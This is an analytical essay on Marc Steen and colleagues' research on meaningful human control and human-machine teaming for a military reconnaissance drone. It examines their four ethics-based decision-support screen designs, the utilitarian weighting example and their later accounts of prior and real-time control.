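# Marc Steen on meaningful human control and human-machine teaming for drones

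## What Steen and his colleagues mean by control and teaming

Marc Steen is a Dutch researcher at TNO, the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research. He works on the ethics of digital technology, often in justice, safety and security. TNO's profile page *Marc Steen* lists three degrees in industrial design engineering from Delft University of Technology, including a doctorate, and a master's in constitutional law from the Open Universiteit. He worked at the electronics company Philips and the telecoms company KPN before joining TNO, according to the notes to Byford and Steen's podcast episode *Doing Ethics with Marc Steen* (2023). His main subject at TNO is responsible innovation, which means trying to anticipate and steer a technology's effects on society while people are still developing it. He often draws on virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle about which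 character traits people should cultivate to live well together.

A Dutch law dating from 1932 gives TNO the task of making applied research serve the public interest. TNO reported turnover of €831.3 million for 2025, of which €395.7 million, just under half, came from the government. Part of that money pays for tasks that TNO carries out for the Ministry of Defence. Steen's work on military drones therefore comes from an organisation whose funders include a likely user of such systems, which is a reason to read its hopeful claims about them with some care.

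In May 2022 Steen, Jurriaan van Diggelen, Tjerk Timan and Nanda van der Stap published a paper in *AI and Ethics* on how soldiers could keep control of a highly autonomous reconnaissance drone. One of its main terms is meaningful human control (MHC), the requirement that people's perception, judgement and decisions govern what a system does, so that people remain morally responsible for it. The phrase comes from the debate on weapons that select their own targets. Control is not meaningful if people micro-manage the machine or go along with whatever it does.

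Human-machine teaming (HMT) means organising work so that people and machines share and coordinate tasks. Steen and his colleagues use the term in a strict and a loose sense. In the strict sense, people and machines are teammates who share tasks and even "responsibilities", which the authors put in inverted commas because they do not think a machine can bear moral responsibility. In the loose sense, HMT is little more than a drone passing its sensor data to a person through a screen. The person sees the data through a decision support system (DSS), software that presents it with other information, such as red flags for particular risks, and leaves the decision to people.

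### Two soldiers, one drone and a tablet

Steen and his colleagues invented a state in which a separatist insurgent group uses terrorism against the population. The government asks the United Nations for support, and the Security Council mandates a group of countries to send a peace mission. Its aims include preventing violence from escalating and supporting the government's administration and law enforcement. Legally, this is a non-international armed conflict, so the key rule is Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions. It forbids force against anyone who takes no part in the fighting, including soldiers who have laid down their weapons or are wounded or ill. Reconnaissance must also respect distinction (telling combatants from non-combatants), proportionality (weighing force against its aim) and precaution (checking carefully before and during any use of force).

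The team in the field consists of two soldiers and one drone. One soldier leads the team and talks to headquarters. The other operates the drone and watches its cameras and other sensors through the DSS, which runs on a tablet. Steen and his colleagues chose an unarmed drone to keep some distance from the polarised dispute over autonomous weapons. The drone does most of its own flying. It keeps to designated areas, plans a route past the places it has to survey, and circles a building to see it from several sides. If someone jams its radio, it returns to its take-off point before its power runs out.

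The team works through three steps that the military abbreviates as DRI. The soldiers detect a building, object or person that may be of interest, try to recognise what it is, and then identify it. The operator judges whether the people in the picture are combatants, using labels such as "enemy troops, threat" or "non-combatants, unimportant", and proposes a decision to the team leader. Often the leader will only decide to pass the sighting to headquarters for a closer look, but such a report can lead to the use of lethal force. A low-flying drone can also do harm because villagers may see it as a threat and turn against the mission.

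Steen and his colleagues sometimes refer to the operator's control and sometimes to the soldiers'. The difference matters because one person looks at the screen and someone else decides.

### Other accounts of control

Steen and his co-authors distinguish their view of MHC from two others. One is pure remote operation, in which a person steers the machine throughout. This gives a great deal of human control, but it makes no use of the drone's autonomy and forces the soldier to micromanage. The other is to program ethics into the machine so that its software does the moral reasoning. They think this puts morality in the wrong place. They prefer what Pim Haselager and Giulio Mecacci call "moral crutches", AI that supports people's moral agency rather than replacing it. Their view is not entirely opposed to programmed ethics, since they offer their work as a supplement to research on it, and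 their own drone obeys rules with some moral weight, such as which areas to stay out of.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) had already given a more exact account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They began by observing that a human "in the loop" may control nothing important, like someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. They then drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, which holds that people are responsible for an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven let that process include machines, and derived two conditions for MHC.

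Steen and his colleagues call one condition tracking, which means that the system's behaviour has to vary with the relevant facts and with the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it. Suppose a commander wants to know whether there are children at a target. The system tracks that fact if it would report children when, and only when, they are there. It must also act differently if the commander's reasons change. Their example of failure is an image classifier that sorted wolves from huskies very well, but did it by detecting snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

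The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that the same person must understand both. If programmers know a machine's limits but think the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the machine, nobody meets the condition.

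Control can therefore lie with designers, commanders or legislators rather than with an operator at the moment of action. Having control does not make an action right. For example, a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law of war is in control and is culpable.

The 2022 paper takes its definition of MHC from this account but leaves out the two conditions, which is a pity, because the designs could have been tested against them. Tracking requires that the DSS show something different if the armed men in the picture were in fact farmers. Tracing requires that the soldier with the tablet, or someone behind that soldier, know where the drone's recognition software goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also say that designers have a duty to build systems whose users can check whether the system lets them do what they ought to do, and a good DSS would be one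 way to meet that duty.

### Automation and control as two axes

Steen and his colleagues draw on the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman to consider how much the drone should do by itself. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) proposed treating automation and human control as two separate axes, so that a design can score high on both. Engineers had long placed them at opposite ends of one line, where more automation meant less human control. An influential example is the ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human.

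He illustrates this with a pump for pain relief. A plain morphine drip has little automation and gives the patient little control. A machine that picks the dose from sensor readings adds only automation. A trigger that the patient squeezes, with a lockout of six to ten minutes to prevent overdosing, adds mostly control. He favours a design that combines both. The patient squeezes the trigger, and the software adjusts the dose to the patient and the disease and blocks an overdose.

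Both automation and human control can be excessive. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers trusted an automatic system so completely that they left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes that a simple interlock would prevent. For the drone, Steen and his co-authors consider automation excessive when the drone takes over morally sensitive tasks that people do better, and human control excessive when operators have too many tasks, or repetitive ones that the machine does better. A soldier who had to steer every turn while also studying the picture would be an obvious example of excessive control.

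Sources differ on how bad it is to combine high automation with low human control. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) treats the whole combination as excessive autonomy, and gives the example of trading algorithms that could upset a market before any trader reacts. Shneiderman is more lenient and puts airbags and pacemakers in the same category, because they have to act before a person could. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) likewise treats the right mix of automation and control as dependent on context. The drone example supports the lenient view, because when the drone's radio fails and it flies home, nobody can control it, but it is doing what its operators would want.

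Relying on Shneiderman creates two difficulties. First, he offers no way to measure either axis and says that objective measures still need to be developed. The advice from Steen and his colleagues to give the drone an appropriate amount of autonomy, "not too much, not too little", is therefore hard to dispute but also hard to apply. Second, Shneiderman writes that "Computers are not teammates" and thinks designers do better once they drop the idea. This conflicts with HMT in the strict sense. In the loose sense, the disagreement is mostly about wording, since Steen and his colleagues also deny that the drone is a moral agent and in the end say only that it can behave "as if it were a team member".

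### The argument and its weak point

The authors never number the steps of their argument, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Only people can be morally responsible; machines cannot.
2. To be responsible, a person needs information, about how things stand and what may follow, and freedom to act, which here means freedom to interpret the system's output and use one's own judgement.
3. A well-designed DSS supplies the information and preserves the freedom.
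4. So human-machine teaming through a DSS can promote MHC.

Steen and his colleagues assume premise 1, citing others who argue for it, and acknowledge that people debate whether machines can have responsibilities. That debate matters little here, because the soldiers would still be responsible even if a machine could also bear some kind of responsibility. But the premise does not show that the responsible person must be one of the two soldiers. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, it could be a designer or a commander far away. To keep the decision with the team, Steen and his colleagues also need their claim that people are better than drones at morally sensitive tasks. That claim is about abilities, and it may not hold for every task or remain true.

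A responsible person plausibly needs both things in Premise 2, but they are not enough. A soldier can have the facts on the screen and every formal freedom, yet be too rushed to respond to the facts or unaware that others will hold the team to account for the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include both points in their account. Freedom also means something narrower in an army than elsewhere. Steen and his co-authors admit that soldiers must obey orders while using discretion in how they interpret them.

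The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is an empirical claim. Steen and his colleagues raise the main objection themselves. If a DSS leads operators always to follow its output, or always to disregard it, they have very little meaningful control. Operators who always follow it are in effect letting the software decide, while those who always disregard it lose the information that was supposed to make them responsible. The two halves of the premise can also conflict, because the more the software selects and interprets before anything reaches the screen, the less the operator can judge independently. Research on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough, suggests that the danger is real. Shneiderman adds that people find it hard to stay vigilant when they seldom have to act.

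An operator who agrees with a very accurate system 99 times in 100 can still be in control if they would have disagreed had the system been wrong. This is the tracking condition applied to the soldier and the software together. Testing it would require introducing errors into the DSS and counting how many the operators catch, because the rate of agreement alone is not enough. Steen and his colleagues did not run such a test. They describe their scenarios as thought experiments and their screen designs as illustrations that nobody should implement as they stand. The lack of a test does not undermine their conclusion, which is only that a DSS can promote MHC if it is designed so that people neither obey nor ignore it by habit.

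### Where the four perspectives come from

The 2022 paper uses four ethical perspectives to work out what such a DSS should show: utilitarianism, which looks at outcomes; deontology, which looks at duties and rights; relational ethics, which looks at relationships and power; and virtue ethics. Steen, Neef and Schaap (2021) used almost the same four in *A Method for Rapid Ethical Deliberation in Research and Innovation Projects*. They wanted a method for colleagues who found ethics abstract and slow and expected it to get in the way of innovation. Both works refer to a textbook by Ibo van de Poel and Lambèr Royakkers that covers roughly the same traditions.

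The method begins with an intake of about 30 minutes, in which one or two facilitators learn what a project is for. Several days later comes a workshop of about an hour, ideally with the same people. The project members describe the problem they want to solve and walk through a possible solution in practical terms. They name the values at stake, and then discuss them with four sets of questions:

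- **Consequences:** What good and bad effects could the innovation have, how do these fall on different groups, and what side effects might nobody intend?
- **Duties and rights:** What mandate does the organisation have, which rules apply, and does the innovation affect fundamental rights such as dignity or equality?
- **Virtues:** Which virtues do the users need, and does the innovation help or hinder them in cultivating these?
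- **Relationships:** Whose dealings with whom would change, for better or worse, and what happens to differences in power?

At the end the project members write down what they have learned and what they will do next.

Steen and colleagues tried this on four TNO projects in policing and public safety and looked for "aha" moments, when participants saw their project in a new way. Each perspective produced such moments in two or three of the projects. One project concerned citizens who track down and arrest suspected child abusers themselves. Discussing duties led to the idea of planned handovers to the police before the meeting with the suspect turns violent. Another team was considering software to scan neighbourhood watch chats for early signs of trouble, and found it could not say which police task this would belong to.

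The other two projects resemble the drone case. One was a dashboard for police staff who look up background information while officers rush to an emergency. The discussion turned to making these operators aware of their own biases, so that they would not follow the system unthinkingly. The other would adapt a tool for assessing the risk of violent radicalisation so that it could assess young people at risk of sliding into organised crime. The existing tool shows which indicators are present and which are missing, but it gives no numerical score, and the professional has to interpret the indicators. The central idea of the 2022 DSS already appears here in a police setting, where people are shown the grounds for a judgement and have to make it themselves.

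The trial provides thin evidence. The researchers ran the workshops themselves, with colleagues from their own organisation, and recorded what participants experienced, not whether the projects turned out better. They warn that a single quick session could become "ethics washing", a show of ethics without the substance. The trial also tested something different from what the drone requires. Its participants were designers with an hour to talk, whereas the 2022 paper puts the same perspectives on a tablet used by a soldier who may have to decide at once.

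## Four ethical theories turned into four designs

Steen and his colleagues sketched a drone and a screen for each of the four theories. The sketches are crude, but to draw a screen they had to choose what to show on it, and those choices reveal many of the problems with each theory.

### Utilitarianism: adding up the effects

Utilitarianism judges an action by its outcomes for everyone it affects. The right action is the one with the best balance of good over bad.

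The utilitarian drone lists its possible actions, calculates a utility, u, for each, and takes the action with the highest score. The 2022 paper gives this formula:

u = 5t + 3p + 1r

Here t is the safety of the mission's own troops, p is the local population's "hearts and minds", and r is the drone's ability to return safely to base. The weights have to fit the mission's rules of engagement (a military's rules on when and how its members may use force) and the values of both the home country and the host country. In the paper's example, the drone chooses between flying high and flying low:

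| | Weight | High flight | Low flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troop safety (t) | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Population (p) | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| Return to base (r) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Utility (u)** | | **12** | **5** |

The drone therefore flies high. Steen and his colleagues call this a gross simplification and admit two general difficulties. Soldiers' safety and a population's trust are incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure. Someone also has to decide which outcomes to count and how far away in space and time those outcomes can be.

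The example avoids the problem of incommensurable values, because nobody has to trade the soldiers' interests against the villagers'. Flying low is no safer for the troops, upsets the villagers, and makes the return slightly harder, so flying high is better with any positive weights.

A small variation that is not in the paper brings the conflict back. Suppose low flight gives the soldiers a better view of threats and scores 3 on troop safety instead of 2. Its total rises to 15 − 6 + 1 = 10, still below high flight's 12, but the result now depends on the weight given to troop safety. With a weight of w, high flight scores 2w + 2 and low flight scores 3w − 5, so low flight wins once w exceeds 7. A commander who gives troop safety a weight of 8 sends the drone low over the village, and one who gives it 6 does not. The formula does not determine which weight is right. The choice of scale can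 also change the result. If the weight stays at 5 but an engineer scores troop safety on a scale with twice as many points, the 2 and 3 become 4 and 6, and low flight wins by 25 to 22.

The screen is better than the formula. It shows an object that the drone could not classify, with a small green bar for benefits to local civilians and a large red bar for risks to the troops, so the soldiers can see the two effects separately and weigh them. Three buttons set the scope of the assessment. S covers less than a kilometre and less than an hour, M several kilometres and several hours, and L up to 100 kilometres and 48 hours, with more uncertainty. The buttons let the commander see what the assessment includes and explain the decision later. However, the paper proposes to count effects over several days, and even L covers only two, though a village could easily resent a low-flying drone for longer.

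A more basic objection follows from *Ethics for Drone Operators* by the military ethicist Peter Olsthoorn. He explains that utilitarianism counts everyone's life and happiness equally, so soldiers should take as much care, and run as much risk, to spare enemy civilians as they would to spare their own. By that standard the formula is hardly utilitarian. It gives the most weight to the troops, and its only term for the villagers measures their attitude to the mission rather than their welfare, so villagers who are too frightened to complain might score quite well.

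The best reply is that the formula is only a placeholder, and designers could add a term for civilians' safety with the same weight as the troops'. The green bar on the screen already covers this. An army might not accept equal weights, though. Olsthoorn thinks they may be too much to expect of regular soldiers defending their own country, but somewhat easier to expect in many of today's armed drone operations, where the operators run almost no risk. The two soldiers in the scenario are in the field, so they face more risk than those operators.

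### Deontology: duties on a tablet

Deontology starts from human dignity and autonomy. It is about the duties people owe to others and the rights those others have, and under it good outcomes alone are not enough to justify an action.

A drone lacks the "good will" that Immanuel Kant required of a moral agent, so Steen and his colleagues settle for what they call a watered-down version, made of rules. The drone must stay inside one area and out of another, which matters because conflicts have escalated after someone crossed a border. It can also follow some if-then rules of engagement. If it sees civilians, they must be protected. If it sees an imminent threat to the troops, it proposes a closer look, and the soldiers decide what to do. Steen and his colleagues do not discuss a gap in the rule about civilians: the team is still trying to find out whether the people in the picture are civilians.

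The DSS suggests duties and rights that are likely to be relevant, and the soldiers judge whether they apply. It also connects the soldiers to their commanding officers, which leaves a record for anyone who later has to reconstruct the decision. The authors admit that duties can conflict, for example when soldiers must fight the enemy but also limit harm to bystanders, and that such conflicts are hard to resolve during an operation. Soldiers' duty to obey orders already limits their freedom to judge, and the link to commanders may limit it further, since soldiers who can always ask a superior may stop making decisions themselves.

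The paper's example of a duty the DSS might propose is protecting civilians' rights under Article 4 of the Fourth Geneva Convention. But in the *Geneva Convention Relative to the Protection of Civilian Persons* (1949), Article 4 defines who counts as a protected person and states no duty. A protected person is someone who, in a conflict or occupation, is in the hands of a party or occupying power of which they are not a national. In the conflict the paper imagines, a mission helps a government against insurgents at that government's request. Article 4 does not apply there, because under Article 2 the Convention covers conflicts between states that are parties to it, and occupation.

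Article 3 does apply, and Steen and his colleagues themselves name it as the key rule in their scenario. Other parts of the Convention apply in such a conflict only if the parties agree to them. Steen and his colleagues say they discuss law only briefly, but a similar slip on a soldier's screen would be dangerous, because the citation would look authoritative and the soldier would have no time to look it up during an operation.

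Olsthoorn objects more generally that following rules can make people less able to see the moral side of what they are doing. A soldier who has ticked off three duties on a tablet, for example, may not look for a fourth. Olsthoorn also gives the best reply to this objection, which is that armies do not leave some decisions, such as whether to torture, to individual soldiers, however virtuous they are. Clear rules can turn a dilemma into a test of integrity, where the soldier knows what is right and has to resist pressure to do otherwise. Olsthoorn cites research by Michelle Schut which found that military personnel without guidelines for such situations experience more dilemmas. This makes moral injury, the lasting distress of having acted against one's conscience, more likely. These are good reasons to have a few firm rules, but weaker reasons to give soldiers a long list on a screen.

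### Relational ethics: the people in the picture

Relational ethics draws on feminist ethics and the ethics of care, and treats people as interdependent and as both emotional and rational. It focuses on particular relationships and who holds power in them, rather than on general rules or totals as the other theories do.

A relational drone would detour around a religious building or a cultural event to signal to people on the ground that flying over it would be wrong. Steen and his colleagues compare this to the blue helmets that show that UN personnel have a mandate to protect. The drone might also switch between a "pro-social" mode and a "neutral observer" mode. They expect this to be difficult, because computers are bad at open-ended social situations and people readily attribute emotions to robots. Villagers who trust a friendly drone may lose that trust when its behaviour changes, and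 armies can use friendly behaviour to deceive.

The detour itself could be deceptive, since the drone can keep filming the building from the side. It is an honest sign of respect if the commanders have decided to respect the building, but it misleads the villagers if the commanders only want them to relax while intelligence is being gathered.

The relational design "puts a face" on people. When the drone finds a hospital, the DSS displays the name and photograph of its manager, and shows that the hospital also provides jobs and distributes food and water. People would therefore lose much more than medical care if the building were damaged. This is probably the information in the four designs most likely to change a decision. It may be wrong, and fighters may pose as civilians. The authors answer that the DSS can also show conflicting information and leave the soldiers to judge it.

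They do not discuss the risk that soldiers will favour people whose faces appear on the screen. The hospital manager is in a database, but a family sheltering behind the hospital probably is not. They come close when they discuss utilitarianism and cite Peter Singer's example of a drowning child. Most people would rescue a child from a nearby pond, but they hesitate to save distant children from malaria. A photograph makes the manager feel closer to the soldiers but does not change how they see anyone else. This should worry anyone who takes relational ethics seriously, because the people missing from databases often have the least power.

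The best design would keep the relationships and drop the photograph. Knowing that the hospital supplies the water helps everyone who drinks it, whether or not they appear in a database. The screen could also mark where the databases have no information. Leaving out the photograph would also protect the manager if insurgents captured the tablet.

### Virtue ethics: learning from Lieutenant Jones

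Virtue ethics is about what kind of person to be and how people develop good character through practice. Each virtue is a mean between too much and too little, and the mean depends on the person and the situation.

The authors illustrate this with an attack on someone in the street. Stepping in may be courageous for an athletic person who knows how to handle a fight. It would be reckless for a frail person, who would show courage by staying put and phoning the police.

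Steen and his colleagues attribute virtue to people, not drones, because virtue requires acting for the right reasons and with the right feelings. They still imagine a virtuous drone, and admit in a note that this can look contradictory. Its purpose would be to contribute to the mission, and it would flourish by giving its operators clear, trustworthy and useful information. It would start with general rules, try out actions and learn from the results, including those of other drones, which is reinforcement learning described in Aristotle's terms.

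The screen reminds the operator of virtues that the situation may call for, such as humility, compassion or loyalty. It also shows an exemplar, a person whose conduct is worth learning from, such as "Lieutenant Jones in Peace Mission, 2018". Ideally the operator already knows the case from training. The authors say the hard part is working out which virtues matter and where the mean lies. A one-word reminder does little to help with this, because an operator who sees "courage" on the screen still has to decide whether it means reporting a sighting or refusing to go along with the team's reading of it.

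The paper does not say who would choose the exemplars. An army would be tempted to choose people who had served it well, and Olsthoorn observes that military codes mostly concern colleagues and the organisation, with little about civilians. He retells a case from Peter Lee that would suit the library. On her first day supervising the crew of a Reaper, an armed drone, an acting sergeant insisted that the object on the back of a Taliban target's motorbike was a child. Everyone else present thought it was a parcel, but she was right. Olsthoorn adds that she would have been equally courageous if it had been a parcel. A library of successes would leave out that version, and operators might learn that an act is courageous only if the person turns out to be right.

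The paper also suggests that the DSS would probably use data on each operator's current virtues. Someone would have to record who hesitated, who objected and how often. In *A Framework to Integrate Ethical, Legal, and Societal Aspects*, Steen, Hogenelst and Huijgen (2025) consider a milder kind of monitoring, in which a soldier wears a device behind the ear that boosts alertness with small electrical pulses, while a commander monitors its use and sets the maximum. They note that consent works differently in a culture of hierarchy and obedience, and that the commander's role raises questions about the soldier's agency. A record of someone's character would be far more intrusive than a record of device use, and soldiers who knew about it might change their behavior to look better in it. It would help if operators kept their own records and used them only in debriefings.

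A further objection, which the paper does not raise, comes from virtue ethics. A person who has a virtue acts on it out of habit, so a soldier who needs a tablet to remember compassion does not yet have that virtue. The best reply is that the reminders are for learners and refer to cases the soldiers have already discussed, but then most of the learning has to happen away from the tablet.

### When the theories disagree

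Steen and his colleagues propose combining the four perspectives because each can make up for another's limits. For example, a utilitarian estimate of harm to civilians will be too low until someone learns that the hospital distributes water. Duties can rule out an attack on a wounded fighter, however much safer it would make the troops, and outcomes can help decide between conflicting duties. Attention to outcomes also corrects virtue ethics, which Olsthoorn considers rather self-regarding. He favours a mixed approach to teaching ethics and notes that most people already give some role to rules, virtues and consequences.

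The US Naval War College teaches the same four perspectives. *Identifying Moral Perspective Preferences in National Security Professionals* (Shanks Kaurin, Baker and Perry, 2025) describes how instructors there compare them to four traffic cameras at a junction. Anyone deciding who caused an accident would want to see all four recordings. The comparison works better for facts than for verdicts, because a utilitarian and a Kantian can agree on everything that happened and still disagree about what someone should have done.

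The three authors also gave their students a 12-question quiz on which perspective they preferred. Individuals varied widely, but the ethics of care scored highest in all four groups of more than 100 students. The quiz is a teaching tool that nobody has validated as a psychological test. Still, the result suggests that many soldiers would not find the relational screen strange, and that soldiers might not pay equal attention to four panels of equal size.

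*The Use of the "Ethical Triangle" in Military Ethical Decision Making* (Kem, 2006) shows how the theories can conflict by applying principles, consequences and virtues to a dilemma facing a fictional Major Smith. A company commander has captured an insurgent leader who boasts that a car bomb will go off within 30 minutes. The trained interrogators have gone, and the commander offers to force the location out of the prisoner. The rules forbid this. The consequences seem to Smith to favour it, because hurting one man could save many lives, although he realises that this is a short-term view. Considering virtues doesn't settle the question, because he has heard senior officers defend either course. Kem doesn't say what Smith should do, but tells readers to choose the action that best represents Army values, which is also the last step of the Army procedure he criticises as simplistic.

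Someone therefore has to rank the perspectives. Steen and his colleagues ask whether the soldier, the commander or somebody higher up should do this, and leave the question open. DEOMI's *Ethical Decision-Making Strategies* (2023), a US military guide, has users apply six ethical "lenses" and then judge which option is best, so the individual does the weighing. Blanding (2025), in *Enhancing Ethical Decision-Making*, notes that leaders may put rules and law ahead of efficiency.

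Whoever sets the utilitarian drone's weights at 5 and 3 does part of the ranking before the soldiers see anything. TNO's *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI* (2023) describes similar machine-readable moral models, which people set in advance and which can also support decisions during an operation.

The most defensible approach is probably to first rule out options that violate the law or firm prohibitions, and then use all four perspectives to compare the remaining options. The perspectives would no longer have equal weight, but each would still be useful. Major Smith would also have an answer, since torture would be ruled out before he starts counting lives.

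### From the tablet to the briefing room

Steen and his colleagues compare their thought experiments to trolley problems, but with more variables and more open ends. In Philippa Foot's original 1967 version, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer towards five people or towards one. *The Problem with the Trolley Problem and the Need for Systems Thinking*, Steen's later column for *Communications of the ACM* (2024), criticises how people use such problems. He objects to the idea that engineers can solve ethical questions by calculation or by surveying people's preferences, and he thinks two options are far too few. He asks why the tram had no horn, whether the company had cut its maintenance budget and whether the driver had rested. These questions reveal many ways to prevent the accident before anyone has to choose a track.

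The altitude example is open to the same criticism, since it offers two options and a calculation. A team that looked at the wider situation might warn the village beforehand or fly on another day. The other designs do better, because the hospital screen puts the building in its local context and debriefings provide the kind of feedback Steen recommends. But none of the four screens has a place for an option that the software did not list. Kem's procedure does include a step for finding another course of action.

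Many of these extra options are available only before take-off, which is a good reason to use the four perspectives in briefings. Steen and his colleagues suggest using them in debriefings and training as well. They are unsure whether soldiers could apply all four at once during an operation, and wonder whether soldiers could take them in turn or divide them among themselves. If a team of two divided them, each soldier would have to take two perspectives, and one of them would also have to watch the drone's cameras.

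There is some evidence that ethics tools and training can help outside the moment of action. The University of St Andrews' *Evaluating war through ethics with the Ethical Decision Assessment Framework* describes a tool for military planners that its developers tried in a war game in 2022. Participants supported the project, but their support is little evidence that their decisions improved.

Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, offer stronger evidence. They assessed training in which leaders in a US infantry brigade discussed film scenes with their soldiers, seven to eight months into a 15-month deployment in Iraq. Reports of misconduct fell, and 97% of participants said the training made clear how to respond to non-combatants. But reports can fall without behaviour improving, and Warner and colleagues found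 that the frequency and intensity of combat predicted unethical behaviour more strongly than any other factor.

The form of the training seems to matter. *Compromised Conscience*, a review of moral injury among firefighters, paramedics and police officers, reports that military ethics training has been ineffective when it focused on theory and legal rules. In one assessment of US forces in Iraq, more than 28% of soldiers had faced ethical situations they did not know how to handle, despite their ethics training. This evidence favours working through a case like Lieutenant Jones's with an experienced leader over putting a list of duties on a screen.

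## How the account of control changed in later work

The 2022 paper leaves "morally salient" decisions to people but does not define the term. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023), a chapter that Steen co-wrote, gives a stricter account. It defines a moral decision as any decision that affects human values, which include privacy, freedom and comradeship as well as life and physical safety. Meaningful human control then requires that people be able to make all the moral decisions, so they need enough time, information and situation awareness (an accurate understanding of what is happening around the machine and what the machine is doing). It also requires that machines make no moral decisions, though they may carry out ones that people made beforehand.

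Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had judged control by whether a whole system responds to people's reasons. The 2023 chapter defines it by who does which task, which is easier for a designer to work with but also more demanding. For example, a reconnaissance drone affects someone's privacy whenever it points its camera into a yard. Taken literally, the chapter's definition requires a person to approve every such shot or to have decided on it before take-off.

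The chapter also rules out "any autonomous machine behavior that influences the decision's outcome". That would forbid the DSS, because its choice of which red flags to show influences the soldiers' decisions. The authors cannot mean this, since elsewhere they let software help with a moral task by comparing courses of action or estimating collateral damage. The sensible reading is that a machine may inform a moral decision but not make it.

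### A torpedo, a mine and a vessel

Van Diggelen and colleagues use three naval weapons to test the line between making a decision and carrying it out. A guided torpedo makes no moral decision when it hits its target, because people made that decision at launch. A smart mine explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain kind of ship. An unmanned vessel attacks any contact that it classifies as a threat. They conclude that these weapons lie on a spectrum with no clear boundary, and that experts have to judge whether a machine has any freedom in interpreting its orders.

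The vessel has that freedom, because "threat" is a judgement about intentions and danger that it makes on the spot. The mine has almost none, since it only matches a sound to a recording. But suppose the ship it detects has just picked up hundreds of shipwrecked civilians. The mine makes no decision about them, and neither did the people who laid it, because they could not have known. The mine therefore meets the second part of the definition but not the first. A machine that only follows its instructions can still be outside meaningful control if the people who instructed it knew too little about the circumstances in which it would act.

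### Control in advance and control in the moment

People exercise prior control when they give instructions that the machine later carries out, and real-time control when they act as the moral problem arises or shortly before. Prior control gives people time to think but makes them guess at the circumstances, which they can see under real-time control, though they may then have only seconds to respond. The 2023 chapter recommends making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for last-minute changes.

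It describes the options as team design patterns, reusable schemes for dividing moral and non-moral tasks between people and machines over time. Two of them use a surveillance drone:

- **Taking over:** The drone surveys an area at low altitude, as the operation plan says. A person watching notices civilians, takes over, and weighs a thorough inspection against the civilians' privacy. The drone then stays low or climbs.
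- **Forbidding beforehand:** Before take-off, a person forbids the drone to fly low over civilians. The drone follows this rule during the mission.

The first pattern requires the person to be paying attention, and the drone has already flown low over the civilians by the time anyone reacts. A sudden handover can also leave someone responsible for a situation they had no real chance to control. The chapter calls this a "moral crumple zone", researcher Madeleine Elish's term for a case where a person takes the blame for a badly designed system.

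The second pattern has the same gap as the deontological drone's rule about civilians. The drone can obey that rule only by deciding for itself who counts as a civilian, much as the vessel decides what counts as a threat. A cruder rule, such as no low flight over any person or village, would leave the drone much less to interpret. In another of the chapter's patterns, the machine only recognises that a situation is morally sensitive and calls a person. The operator would not have to watch constantly, but no one would be called to situations that the machine failed to recognise.

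### Who decides how high the drone flies?

These patterns conflict with the 2022 paper, which Steen and van Diggelen also worked on. In that paper, the utilitarian drone chooses its altitude with a formula that includes the villagers' feelings, and Steen and his colleagues thought it reasonable to delegate that choice. In the 2023 chapter, choosing the altitude over civilians is a moral decision for people to make.

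One way to reconcile the two is to count the weights in the formula as prior control. The chapter offers some support for this when it discusses artificial moral agents, machines that make moral decisions themselves using a computational model of morality. Van Diggelen and colleagues write that if all the values in the model come from people, one might argue that people indirectly control the machine's decisions. They add that this may be the only feasible kind of prior control for very capable machines in complex settings, but acknowledge that some people consider such machines incompatible with MHC.

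But the weights determine only how much the villagers' feelings matter compared with the soldiers' safety. Something still has to judge how much a particular flight would upset a particular village. If a commander sets one score in advance for every low flight over a village, the drone only does arithmetic, and the commander could work out before take-off that it will fly high. This is prior control. If the drone instead estimates the villagers' reaction from its own data, it interprets the situation, and nobody may be able to predict the result. By the chapter's definition, it is then making a moral decision, whoever chose the weights. The 2022 paper only assumes that the drone has access to such scores, so it is compatible with either case.

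A practical solution would be to run the formula before the mission. The software could work through the situations the drone is likely to meet and show the commander what the drone would do in each. The commander could change any choice that looked wrong and approve the rest as instructions. In a situation nobody had listed, the drone would climb and request instructions from the operator. People would then make the decisions in advance, with the formula's help, and the drone would only carry them out.

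### Eight soldiers and a robot dog

The 2023 chapter also reports a small study for the Dutch Ministry of Defence. The researchers imagined an unarmed robot dog, similar to Boston Dynamics' Spot, with the abilities they expected such robots to have in about eight years. Their scenario takes place in the fictional country of Maresland, where an explosion has hit a block of flats and nobody knows whether it was an accident or an attack. One team of three soldiers and five robots searches for victims, while another of the same size covertly gathers intelligence on possible attackers.

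Eight soldiers walked through the mission in virtual reality on a treadmill. Several said that control was important but should not add to their workload, for example by making them approve many of the robot's activities. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. These concerns conflict, because keeping track of five robots also adds to the workload. The researchers added requirements to limit communication and to show where each robot was, and suggested that more prior control could reduce the workload.

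A week later the soldiers returned for a workshop on values. They wanted robots in a supporting role, with people remaining responsible and deciding which victims needed help first. They expected trust to grow slowly, through training and experience on the job, and to vanish quickly. One soldier wanted care always to come before speed. Others raised practical problems that a designer might miss: a camera 70 centimetres above the ground misses things that a standing person would see, and an enemy who spots the robot will know that soldiers are coming.

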